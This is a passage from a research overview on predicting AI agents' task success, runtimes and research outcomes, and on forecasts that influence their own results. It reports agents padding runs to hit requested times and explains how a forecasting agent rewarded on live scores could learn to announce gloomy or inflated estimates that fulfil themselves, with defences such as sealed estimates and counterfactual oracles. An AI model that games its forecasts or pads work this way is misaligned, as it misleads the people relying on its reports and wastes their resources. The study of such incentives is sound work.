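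However, the probes became less accurate when the model reasoned for longer. For GPT-OSS-20B, AUROC fell from 0.78 on the lowest reasoning setting to 0.64 on the highest, although a more complex probe still reached 0.76. The success of a long chain of reasoning may depend on steps the model hasn't yet taken when the probe makes its prediction. On competition questions, the activations predicted how hard people found a question (correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) better than how often the model would answer it correctly (0.40 to 0.64).

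*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) extended the approach to agents that wrote database queries, Python functions and system commands, testing three small open models on each kind of work. In all nine combinations of model and task, a predictor based on activations had a better AUROC and Brier score than predictors based on the probabilities the model gave its own words. The best activation-based predictor in each combination had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.84. These predictors used activations from the whole run, so they can help people decide whether to trust finished work but not whether to start it. The runs were also short, with at most ten turns.

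Mammen and colleagues compared results across different tasks, so their predictors may have detected hard tasks instead of failing attempts. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this with two other models that had attempted each coding task ten times. Within a task, probes on the first ten turns had average AUROCs of only 0.51. The activations did reveal which software project the agent was working on and how long the run had been. For one of the two models, three simple measures of run length predicted success across tasks better than the best probe did. However, *Doomed from the Start*, which used different tasks, reports substantial savings from using probes to stop runs early.

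A company that uses a model over the internet usually can't read its activations, so only the provider could offer predictions based on them. The company can still ask how much better those predictions are than a forecast based on the task description and the outcomes of similar tasks.

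## Judging the feasibility of research projects

Suppose a company asks an agent whether sensor readings could predict which of its pumps will fail within the next month. The project might take a year, whereas a coding task usually ends within hours, in a test that passes or fails. By the end of that year, the team may be predicting something else, such as which valves will leak. The team may also find that the readings contain no warning of pump failure. The project would then have missed its aim, but it could still save the company from buying 5,000 more sensors.

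Comparable projects are scarce, and public records leave out most of the failures. The NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, is unusually well documented. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the volunteers cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 recorded steps. Two of the most active contributors told METR that most of the time had gone into ideas that didn't work, so someone who studied only the 82 steps would wrongly expect nearly every idea to help.

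Researchers have therefore mostly tested forecasts on easier questions, whose answers arrive sooner or already exist.

### Choosing between two ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could predict which of two research ideas would do better on the same benchmarks. Both ideas in a pair came from the same conference paper, and the one that won on more benchmarks counted as better. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it search for related papers. It was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, compared with 52% without the training.

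For 45 of the pairs, 25 experts also made predictions, five for each topic. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (49%) and the trained system on 29 (64%). With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the system runs from about 50% to 77%. Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, which is weak evidence of a shared view of what works, because five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time.

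Strong agreement among experts doesn't guarantee accuracy either, so a panel's approval is a poor substitute for an actual outcome. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) describes experts who predicted the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different visitors different versions of a web page. The experts agreed far more than chance would explain, yet only 48.5% of their predictions were right. A majority vote of 15 experts got 24 of 50 tests right.

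Wen and colleagues scored the models more strictly than the experts. They gave each model every pair of ideas twice, in opposite orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed at random each time would be right on 25% of pairs, while an expert who guessed once would be right on 50%. GPT-4.1's 52% before training may therefore reflect some knowledge. If it answered consistently on 70% of the pairs, for example, it was right on 74% of those.

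To guard against leaked answers, the researchers made sure that at least one idea in each test pair appeared after GPT-4.1's training cutoff, limited the search to papers from before that date, and left results out of the summaries. They also had a language model propose 289 superficial features the system might rely on, such as mathematical complexity. Accuracy averaged 81% on pairs where the feature favoured the better idea and 69% where it didn't. Such features may therefore explain part of the system's success, but probably not most of it.

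The safest test used 33 unpublished ideas, each paired with an existing method. The system was right on 21 of them (64%), with a confidence interval of 47% to 78%. Always betting against the new idea would have done just as well if 21 of the 33 ideas failed to beat the existing method.

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a much smaller model on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. It was right on 77% of the test pairs, compared with 61% for GPT-5, but the training and test ideas came from the same years. On 705 pairs from other fields, with results from 2024 or later, both models were right 46% of the time. The drop could be due to the new fields, the later dates or the inclusion of near-ties, which the main test had excluded.

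Comparisons like these help when a company has decided to try something but can't try everything. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models picked the better of two machine learning solutions 61.5% of the time. Even at that accuracy, an agent that used the predictions to decide what to run converged six times as fast. In *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026), a research agent's average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711 when a model chose which candidates to run, and to 0.729 when the model could run small pilot experiments before choosing.

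But a comparison doesn't show whether either idea is feasible. Both ways of predicting pump failures might be useless, or the better one might cost ten times as much to develop.

### Predicting the result of a planned experiment

Once someone has designed an experiment, a forecaster can try to predict its result. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested models, with web search turned off, on 405 experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The experiments came from papers published after March 2025, by which time the models' training data had ended. The models predicted 14% to 26% of the results correctly, and human experts about 20%. These scores are not far above guessing, because 40% of the questions were multiple choice with three or four options, and guessing on those alone would get roughly 10% of all the questions right.

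The experts were much better than the models at knowing when to trust their own predictions. The experts were right about 5% of the time when they thought nobody could predict the result without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time when they thought prediction was very feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time however feasible they rated prediction. A company could use the experts' ratings, but not the models', to decide which experiments to skip. The experts can have rated prediction very feasible for at most a quarter of the questions, since they were right on only about 20% overall. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

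*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 288 proposed changes to machine learning programs. Language models had proposed the changes, half of them intended to improve the program's score and half to worsen it in a plausible way. Claude Opus 5.5 made the best predictions. It got the direction right for 82% of the changes, and its predictions shared about half of their variation with the actual changes in score (R² = 0.49). There was no human comparison. Each change was run only once, so chance caused some of the error.

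Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimated large changes. When they fitted a line to the predicted changes as a function of the actual ones, the slope was 0.61 for Opus 5.5, and lower for the others. But any forecaster with imperfect information tends to get a slope below 1 this way, as with forecasts of runtime. A company sees the prediction first and wants to know what to expect, so it needs the slope of actual changes on predicted ones. This equals R² divided by the published slope:

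0.49 / 0.61 = 0.80.

If Opus 5.5 predicts a gain of 10 points, the company should expect about 8. If Kimi K3, the weakest model, predicts the same gain, the company should expect about 6. In this sense, the models predicted changes that were too large.

Records of similar experiments improve such forecasts. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) draws on more than 2,600 experiments that used 171,000 hours on high-end chips. Giving models knowledge from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the rank correlation between their predictions and the outcomes by 0.27. Providing this knowledge could help more than switching to another model.

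A forecaster can also make a prediction after the experiment has started. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed models the first 20% of a training run and asked them to predict the rest. Seeing related runs reduced the error by 39% on loss curves, which track a model's mistakes during training. But none of the methods could reliably identify runs that would fail.

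All these forecasts are made after someone has chosen what to test and how to measure it. In the pump project, those choices may be much of the work.

### Forecasting dated milestones

A milestone forecast can cover a longer period and doesn't require a detailed plan. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turned 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into forecasting questions. One question was whether a method would show, by December 2025, that a certain kind of drug strengthens painkillers in mice without certain side effects. Six models answered such yes-or-no questions correctly about half the time, while always answering "no" would have been correct 57% of the time. The models also predicted dates that were too late, by a median of 6.5 months for GPT-5.4.

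In a smaller comparison, people answered questions about 100 advances in AI correctly 73% of the time, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, an old model that had the same evidence. But the people answered after many of the advances had happened. The researchers told them to skip any they recognised, but vaguer memories may still have helped them.

Some of the models' errors probably come from how Wu and colleagues built the questions. They made many of the "no" questions by altering a real result. In the drug example, the altered question asked whether a method would show that the drug had its preferred action but did not strengthen the painkillers. The recorded answer is "no" because the paper found that the drug did strengthen them, but another laboratory could have published the altered result.

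The late dates may also come partly from the sample, which contains only advances that had happened by March 2026. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that each of many discoveries is equally likely to come in any year from 2025 to 2030. The sample leaves out the discoveries made after March 2026, so the forecaster's dates will look too late for most of the discoveries it includes.

Questions about the future avoid both problems if there is a clear rule for deciding the answer. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well agents use a computer, was 79.6%, and Wu and colleagues asked models to predict when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than any of the models predicted. One question is little evidence of a general bias, but the answer could not have leaked to the models beforehand.

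A milestone for a whole field may be of little use in judging a particular project. Someone will probably learn to predict pump failures eventually, but this company wants to know whether its team can do it with its own sensors and budget.

### Carrying out the ideas

The most direct test of a feasibility judgement is to carry out the idea. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea about prompting language models. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI agent had written the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project, and other experts reviewed the results without knowing who had written the idea.

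| | Expected effectiveness before the work (1–10) | Effectiveness after the work (1–10) | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0.02 |
| AI ideas | 6.0 | 4.1 | 0.17 |

Reviewers rated the AI ideas higher than the human ideas before the projects were carried out and somewhat lower afterwards, although the final difference could be due to chance. The human ideas kept their average score because those that did worse than expected balanced those that did better, but reviewers were apparently no better at picking out the good human ideas than the good AI ones. With only 24 AI ideas, the confidence interval for the correlation between their early and final ratings runs from about −0.25 to 0.54, so the early ratings may have contained some useful information.

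Changes during the projects don't seem to explain the drop. The researchers could adjust details such as datasets but not the central method, and they made about three changes per project. For six AI ideas, they replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, which made those projects less convincing, but leaving out these ideas made almost no difference to the result. The reviewers' comments suggest that the drop occurred because, before the work was done, reviewers often assumed the method would succeed and rarely considered weak comparisons or high computing costs.

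This kind of test is expensive. Payments to the researchers and reviewers came to about $120,000, before computing costs, for 43 small projects designed to fit into three months. Agents that can do the work could make such tests much cheaper, at least for research that needs only a computer. The results may also depend on the team, so an idea that failed here might have worked for another.

### How quickly past outcomes become misleading

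An archive of which jobs agents completed also goes out of date as agents improve. METR reported in November 2026 that the time horizon of AI models, mainly on software tasks, was doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year. The post *METR time horizons now 10x year* found the same annual rate in METR's earlier data.

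The effect on success rates depends on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A simple assumption is

chance of success = H / (H + L),

where H is the time horizon and L is the length of the task. An agent then succeeds on 50% of tasks as long as its horizon and 80% of tasks a quarter as long. If the horizon grows tenfold, so do the odds of success on every task.

| Success rate in a year-old archive | Rate today if the horizon grew tenfold | Rate today if it only doubled |
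|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 2% |
| 10% | 53% | 18% |
| 50% | 91% | 67% |
| 90% | 99% | 95% |

Among old results, only the successes are still good evidence. At METR's rate, a company that relied on the archive would give a job a 50% chance of success when the real chance was 91%, and would reject as nearly hopeless another job that the agent would complete more often than not.

The right-hand column may be more accurate for research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose correctness is hard to check. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that the length of real research tasks its models can handle grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implied. The horizons are also uncertain. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that METR's confidence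 interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a wider range than a year of tenfold growth would cover.

Even experts who follow AI closely have underestimated its progress. On 14 January 2026, a researcher who now works at METR made forecasts about the coming year. About a month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), the researcher judged those about software engineering much too conservative. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR then estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Greenblatt's forecast was therefore probably too low, but its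 upper end might have been right.

A company can measure how outdated its archive is by rerunning some of the old failures. Suppose an agent completed 50 of 100 jobs a year ago. The company gives a random 20 of the 50 failures to its current agent, which completes 14. If the current agent can still do the jobs that succeeded before, its success rate on the whole set is now about 50% + 0.7 × 50%, or 85%.

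### A forecast record for one project

For the pump project, the company can ask for separate forecasts of several milestones and decide in advance how to settle each one. The agent's first forecasts, dated 4 January, might look like this:

| Milestone | Deadline | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer matches at least 400 past failures to complete sensor readings | 1 March | 80% |
| On 200 failures that the agent has not seen, the method warns of at least half, with no more than one false alarm per correct warning | 1 July | 30% |
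| The company has a clear answer: the method passes that test or, with the same limit on false alarms, warns of fewer than 43% of the failures | 1 July | 70% |
| The method meets the same standard in three months of live use | 1 December | 15% |

The third milestone includes a separate forecast for a negative result. With 200 failures, the measured share is uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way, so a result below 43% would be good evidence that the method can't reach 50%. The project has only a 30% chance of producing a working method by July, but its 70% chance of showing whether this approach works may be enough to justify funding it.

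The wording should also specify exactly which result counts. Otherwise, a team could try ten versions of its method on the same 200 failures and report only the luckiest result. A forecasting prompt in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) asks for the median outcome of one specified run and rules out an average over several runs or a best case.

The agent should make new forecasts after a pilot experiment, when the company switches to a newer model, and whenever the question changes. Suppose the team discovers on 20 May that most pump failures start with a leaking valve, and decides to predict leaks instead. The agent lowers its forecast for the July test from 30% to 5% and forecasts a new milestone about leaks. The company keeps all three figures with their dates. On 1 July it records the original milestone as missed, even though the project may be going well.

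Cancelling the old forecast when a project changes its research question can make the agent look better calibrated than it is, just as dropping projects whose scope changed can. Suppose an agent gives 20 projects a 50% chance each. Six reach their milestone, six miss it and eight change their research question first. If the company cancels those eight forecasts, the agent appears perfectly calibrated, with six successes out of 12. If it counts them as misses, the success rate is 30%, and the agent was too optimistic about the original plans. The company can mark the eight separately so that readers can see why they missed.

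Scoring only the latest forecast would reward an agent for waiting until the answer was obvious. One solution is to average the Brier score over every day on which a forecast was in force. For the July test, the forecast was 30% for 136 days and 5% for 42 days, and the milestone was missed, so the score is

(136 × 0.30² + 42 × 0.05²) / 178 = 0.07.

The first forecast alone would have scored 0.09 and the last one 0.0025. To compare two agents, the company should ask both for forecasts on the same dates, since the one that answers later will usually have more information.

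## When the estimate changes the work

A project estimate can affect the outcome it predicts, because it goes to the people who do the work or pay for it, and they can react. The engineers on the pump project, for example, will probably read the agent's forecasts. If they learn that the July test has only a 30% chance of success, the best of them may ask to join another project, which makes failure more likely. Weather forecasters don't have this problem, because their forecasts don't affect the weather.

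The scores described so far assume that the estimate cannot affect the outcome. If it can, a good score may mean that the forecaster understood the work, or only that someone adjusted the work to fit the estimate.

### How an estimate affects its own outcome

Suppose a manager tells an employee that the reports job should take 30 hours. If the job would otherwise have taken 22, the employee may fill the other 8 with tidier layouts, extra checks or a slower pace. This is Parkinson's law, that work expands to fill the time available. If the job would otherwise have taken 40, the employee may work faster, or may save time by checking fewer totals and skipping the hardest reports. Either way, the company's records will show an estimate of 30 hours and a job that took about 30.

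Someone who estimates a task and then does it has the most control over how accurate the estimate looks. A developer who said "three days" can stop on the third day or keep improving the work until then. An agent can do the same if its forecast is still in the session when it starts work. It has a reason to do so if the company rewards accurate forecasts.

The company may welcome some of these effects. A deadline that makes people concentrate saves money, but padding wastes it, and skipped checks may cost more later than they save now. Acting on an estimate can also make it wrong. If an agent forecasts a long delay, the manager may add staff, and the project may then finish earlier than forecast. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives traffic predictions as an example of forecasts that can be self-negating, since drivers avoid a road they expect to be busy.

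### Evidence from human work

The evidence for Parkinson's law is weaker than its fame suggests. According to Chicago Booth Review's *This Deadline-Related Mistake May Be Costing You Money* (2014), the law comes from a humorous essay that Cyril Northcote Parkinson published in the *Economist* in 1955, drawing on his years in the British civil service. The blogger behind Shape of Code, a software blog, looked for research on the law in software projects and found only "arm waving". He isn't surprised, because data on how long tasks take is so hard to get.

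People may also be too ready to believe the law. In the experiments in *More time, more work*, people predicted that someone else would need longer for a task when the time limit was longer, even when they knew that the limit was arbitrary and that the worker had never heard of it. A limit can't slow down someone who doesn't know about it, so these predictions were biased. If an estimate matches a deadline, the deadline may have influenced the estimate, the work or both.

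The best-known argument that estimates change software projects comes from a simulation. In *Impact of Schedule Estimation on Software Project Behavior* (1986), Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick modelled how managers plan and staff a project and how the staff respond to the schedule. In one simulated project, the original method estimated 2,359 person-days and the work took 3,795, an error of 38%. A second method estimated 5,900 person-days, which is 55% above 3,795. But when they reran the simulation with 5,900 as the plan, the project took 5,412 person-days. This reduced the second method's error to 9%, but the project took 43% more work than it had under the original estimate.

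The size of this effect depends on what Abdel-Hamid and Madnick assumed about how people use spare time, so the simulation is weak evidence about real projects. But it does show a problem with testing a new forecaster on finished projects, because only the original estimates could have influenced the work. When Anthropic compared Claude's estimates with those of developers on finished tickets, for example, the developers' estimates could have affected how long the work took, which may have made the developers look somewhat more accurate.

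*Impact of Effort Estimates on Software Project Work* (Jørgensen and Sjøberg, 2001) reports experiments and two case studies of real projects. In one case study, cost had priority and the requirements were incomplete, so the team adjusted the work to fit an estimate that was too low. The other project, which had clear requirements and put quality first, overran its low estimate. In an experiment with programming tasks, people who worked to an overly optimistic estimate spent less effort and made more errors than those with a more realistic one. An evaluator who recorded only the hours would have overrated the accuracy of the optimistic estimates, because people stayed closer to them partly by doing worse work.

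Predictions can also affect when people finish. In *Finishing on time*, Buehler, Peetz and Griffin (2010) ran four experiments, using irrelevant starting numbers to push people towards an early or late prediction, then recording when those people started or finished. The predictions influenced completion times for tasks done in a single session, but not for tasks that needed several. The researchers conclude that a prediction helps people get started, but matters less as a long project goes on.

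This suggests that an estimate changes the work less on a two-year project than on an afternoon's task. But the experiments tested how individuals respond to their own predictions. In a company, managers repeat the estimate in meetings and may cut the scope when the project falls behind, so an estimate could keep affecting the work for years. Most of an agent's jobs today are more like the single-session tasks, because one agent works from start to finish with the instructions in view.

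### Agents that work for a requested time

AgentTime contains the most direct test of how a number affects an agent's work. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran each agent three times on each of their 222 tasks, asking for a different working time in each run. The requested times ranged from about a minute to 60 hours, and for a given task each was typically four times the one before. The only instruction about time was to work on the task for the full period and complete it as well as possible. Agents could stop before or after the requested time, up to a hidden cutoff at twice the task's longest requested time.

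| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in runtime when asked for 16 times more time | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |
| Runs that ended within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Typical factor by which runs missed the request | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Tasks with the same score at the longest and shortest requests | 62% | 63% | 64% |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of the time requested. It ran over on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. Its working time did depend on the request in open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve. On one programming contest problem, it worked for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150. Astra followed the requested time on almost every task. The difference comes mainly from the models, since most of it remained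 when the researchers ran each model in the other's software.

Despite the extra time, scores rose on only 23% to 25% of tasks between the shortest request and the longest, which was typically 16 times as long. Some of the pass-or-fail scores may have been too coarse to detect a small improvement, but the transcripts also contain plenty of padding. On one science question with a request of 75 seconds, Fable had its answer after about 20 seconds and then kept checking the clock until the time was up. The researchers also examined 49 of Astra's punctual runs on practical tasks such as coding and office work. Near the end of 11 runs, the agent was still changing its result or running something it needed. In 24 it was re-checking earlier work, which may or may not have been useful, and in 14 it had apparently finished and was sleeping.

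Asking for a short work time sometimes lowered the score. On one computer-use task, Fable stopped with a score of 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and reached 100% when asked to work for an hour.

These results suggest an easy way to make a poor forecaster look good. Astra's forecasts typically missed its natural runtime by a factor of 2.9, but its runs missed a requested time by a factor of only 1.18. If a company asked Astra for a forecast and then told it to work for exactly that long, the typical error would presumably fall to about 1.2, though Ofengenden and Andriushchenko didn't test this. Astra would be no better at predicting how long a task takes. It could answer "15 minutes" for every task and score about as well.

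The size of the improvement would depend on how strongly an agent responds to the number. Suppose that an agent takes its natural runtime if asked for exactly that, and otherwise

runtime = natural runtime × (requested time / natural runtime)^b,

where b is the slope for runs of the same task. The slopes are 0.24 for Fable, 0.58 for Sol and 0.90 for Astra. A forecast of twice the natural runtime, handed back as a request, would then be off by a factor of 2^(1 − b), which is 1.69 for Fable, 1.34 for Sol and only 1.07 for Astra. The agent that is best at following instructions about time is therefore the one whose forecasts an evaluator most needs to hide.

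A request to work for 20 minutes is a much stronger cue than a note that someone expects the job to take 20 minutes. An agent may ignore the note, or even a forecast it has just written. In the preliminary study where agents forecast and worked in the same session, GPT-5.5 almost never finished close to its forecast, so it clearly wasn't adjusting its work to match. Claude Opus 4.8 finished within a factor of 1.5 of its forecast 64% of the time, but it may just have forecast roughly how long it usually takes.

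### Forecasts that make themselves correct

Suppose a task takes 10 days if the team never hears an estimate, and 6 + 0.5e days if the company announces an estimate of e days. An agent with a perfect understanding of the work forecasts 10 days. If the company announces that forecast, the team takes 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 11 days, one more than forecast. Only an announced estimate of 12 days is correct, because 6 + 0.5 × 12 = 12.

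A different team might never finish in under 10 days, but always fill a longer estimate exactly. The table compares the two.

| Estimate announced | First team takes | Error | Second team takes | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 days | 10 days | 2 | 10 days | 2 |
| 10 days | 11 days | 1 | 10 days | 0 |
| 12 days | 12 days | 0 | 12 days | 0 |
| 20 days | 16 days | 4 | 20 days | 0 |
| 40 days | 26 days | 14 | 40 days | 0 |

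With the second team, every estimate of 10 days or more looks perfect, so the score doesn't measure the forecaster's skill. An agent could pick numbers between 10 and 40 at random and still get a deviation factor, rank correlation and slope of exactly 1. A company that announced 40 days would pay for 30 unnecessary days and still have a perfect estimation record.

*Performative Prediction* recounts the economist Oskar Morgenstern's argument that an influential economic forecast would change what people did and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, replied that a correct public forecast can still exist if the outcome is bounded and changes continuously with the forecast, without sudden jumps. In the example, an announced estimate of zero days is too low, since the first team takes 6, and an estimate of 40 is too high, since it takes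 26. If the time taken changes continuously with the estimate, some estimate between zero and 40 must match the time the team then takes. Such an estimate is called a fixed point.

If the response does jump, there may be no correct single estimate. Suppose a job takes 12 days, but the managers drop a feature whenever the announced estimate is above 10 days, which cuts the job to 8. Any estimate of up to 10 days is then too low, and any higher one is too high. The forecaster can only be right by giving an estimate for each scope, 12 days with the feature and 8 without it.

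There can also be several fixed points. Suppose a team makes a quick repair, which takes 5 days, if the estimate is 8 days or less, and otherwise rewrites the program, which takes 20. An estimate of either 5 or 20 days would turn out to be correct. Whoever makes the estimate effectively decides which project the company gets, and accuracy is no basis for choosing between them.

Computer scientists now study these effects as performative prediction, a framework that Perdomo and co-authors introduced in 2020. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a cycle in which developers fit a model to past outcomes, use it, and find that its predictions have changed the outcomes. Suppose a forecaster first estimates 10 days for a job done by the first team. The job takes 11 days, so the forecaster raises its next estimate to 11. The next similar job takes 11.5 days,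 the one after that takes 11.75, and the estimates approach 12. The company sees its estimates become more accurate each time, while its projects gradually become 20% longer than they were without estimates.

This cycle settles because each extra day in the estimate adds only half a day of work. If it added a day and a half, the estimates would move further from the fixed point each time. Perdomo and co-authors prove more generally that repeated retraining converges if outcomes respond weakly enough to the predictions.

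The proofs of 1954 showed that correct forecasts exist but not how to find them efficiently. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a forecaster can always efficiently find predictions that are calibrated even though they influence the outcome. It also warns that such predictions are not always desirable, and the estimate of 12 days is an example. If a company announced 8 days instead, it would get the work in 10, but the forecast would be off by 2 days.

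### When proper scores reward a false forecast

Proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts only if the forecast can't influence the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most research on scoring rules assumes no such influence, and that a 1956 paper states the assumption explicitly.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when a forecast can affect the outcome, the report with the best expected score generally doesn't match the forecaster's beliefs. For example, a project's chance of success might be 20% plus half of the chance the agent announces, because the company gives more support to projects that look promising.

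| Chance announced | Actual chance | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.24 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.30 |

The only honest forecast is 40%, but the agent gets its best score by announcing that the project can't succeed, which halves the real chance of success to 20%. The expected Brier score is r(1 − r) + (p − r)², where p is the forecast, r is the success rate, and a lower score is better. A gloomy forecast lowers r, which reduces the first term from 0.24 to 0.16 because the outcome is easier to predict when failure is more likely. That gain of 0.08 outweighs the 0.04 penalty for being wrong by 20 points.

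Time estimates create a similar incentive. Suppose a job is equally likely to take 8 or 16 hours, and an estimate of 12 hours doesn't change how the team works. That estimate will be off by 4 hours either way. If the team would stretch the job to exactly 20 hours when given an estimate of 20, an agent scored on absolute error will estimate 20, because its error would then be zero.

For forecasts of success or failure, there is a remedy in theory. If the forecast's influence is limited, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some scoring rules bring the best report as close to an honest one as the evaluator likes. One rule of this type, with higher scores better, is

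score = exp(k × p) × (1/k + outcome − p),

where p is the forecast, the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and k is a positive number that the evaluator chooses. In the example, the best report is 50% if k is 10, when the actual chance is 45%. If k is 100, the best report is 41% and the actual chance is 40.5%.

The rule would be awkward to use because a few confident forecasts would determine an agent's average. Even with k at 10, a forecast of 90% counts about 150 times as much as a forecast of 40%. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that no rule can do the same when there are more than two possible outcomes. A company that wants the chances of finishing on time, finishing late and never finishing therefore can't rely on a better scoring rule.

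How developers train the agent may matter more. Suppose they repeatedly fit it to past outcomes, treating those outcomes as given. In the example, a forecast of 70% leads to a success rate of 55%, which becomes the next forecast and leads to 47.5%, then 43.75%, and so on towards the honest 40%. Researchers call this kind of solution performatively stable, and Oesterheld and colleagues show that this way of training leads to fixed points. If the developers instead reward the agent for its scores on live projects, it can learn that announcing 0% scores best. It can learn this without planning any manipulation, because the training would favour whatever habits produced better scores.

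Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, reaches a similar conclusion about ordinary proper scores using a model in which the user can also carry out audits. For that model, Chan constructs a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to manipulate. It is hard to know whether such a rule would work in a company, since the company would first need some idea of how its forecasts affect its projects.

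### Ways to keep the forecast out of the work

The alternative to changing the score is to stop the forecast from reaching the work, or to measure what happens when it does.

| Remedy | What it does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed estimates | Stop the people doing the work from aiming at the number | Secrecy, and no help if the estimator does the work |
| Separate runs for forecasting and working | Stop an agent from aiming at its own forecast | An extra session, and work runs without time limits |
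| Random disclosure | Measures how much the forecast changes the work | Many jobs |
| Scoring only forecasts that nobody saw | Removes the reward for influencing the outcome | Most outcomes don't count |
| Recording quality and scope | Reveals padding and cut corners | Review time |

**Sealed estimates.** For the reports job, the agent's forecast could go into a file that only the evaluator can open until the work is finished. Keeping other documents from revealing the forecast is harder. If the finance department bases the budget on it, anyone who sees the budget can guess the forecast, so the budget should come from something else, such as the company's usual cost for a database move. Secrecy also gets harder the longer a project lasts, because people will keep asking when it will end.

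Sealing an estimate doesn't work when people estimate their own tasks, because they can't forget the number. The company can ask a colleague for the estimate instead, but then it is testing a different forecaster.

Unlike a person, an agent can forecast in one session and do the work in another that contains no trace of the forecast. AgentTime measured forecasts this way. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also removed each benchmark's own time caps and budgets so that these wouldn't determine how long the agents worked. A company should do the same, since an agent may treat "you have 30 minutes" as an estimate. The 666 runs without a requested duration cost about $10,000 at list prices, or $15 each. Removing the spending limit is therefore affordable for small jobs but could be expensive for a large one.

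The separation isn't quite complete, because the same model may well make the same estimate again at the start of the work session and pace itself by it. An evaluator can search the transcripts for such estimates, though an agent may not write them down.

**Random disclosure.** A company could toss a coin for each job and show the team the forecast only on heads. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats using a predictive model as a causal intervention, like giving someone a drug, and the standard way to measure an intervention's effect is a randomised comparison. If jobs end 10% closer to the forecast on average when the team has seen it, the company has learned how much its ordinary records overstate the forecaster's accuracy.

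A small effect takes a lot of data to detect. If estimates typically miss by a factor of 1.5 and showing them makes jobs 10% longer, the company would need about 900 jobs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. About 50 jobs would be enough if showing the estimates made jobs 50% longer. When an agent does the work, the evaluator can run the same job with and without the estimate in separate copies of the company's systems. This removes the differences between jobs, so the evaluator needs far fewer of them. The evaluator can also show the agent several different numbers for the same job to measure how much the runtime changes.

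**Scoring only what nobody saw.** Sealing some forecasts at random also makes it possible to remove the incentive to manipulate, by scoring only those forecasts. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed this as the "counterfactual oracle", an AI system that answers questions but earns its reward only on random occasions when nobody reads the answer. On those occasions, the answer can't influence anything through its readers, and the rest of the time the system gains nothing from any influence it has. Its best strategy is therefore to predict what would happen if nobody saw the prediction.

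For this to work, the agent must not be able to tell in advance which forecasts the company will hide. If the company hides 5% of them, it can use the rest normally, but it learns slowly, because 1,000 jobs produce only 50 scores. Hiding half would produce 500, but the company would have to plan half of its jobs without the agent's help. This is similar to running a few randomly chosen rejected projects to check pessimistic forecasts, and a company could use the same random draw for both.

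This removes the reward for manipulation but doesn't make the forecasts correct once people see them. An agent trained this way would forecast 10 days for the first team's task, and the task would take 11 days once the company announced that forecast.

Even when a company can't hide a forecast from the team, it can record the quality and scope of the work as well as the time. If the team finishes the reports job in exactly 30 hours, the evaluator should also know how many of the 200 reports match the old totals and how many hours of repairs follow in the next three months. The reviewer who checks this shouldn't know the estimate. Without these records, a team that cuts corners to meet a low estimate looks the same as one that received an accurate estimate.

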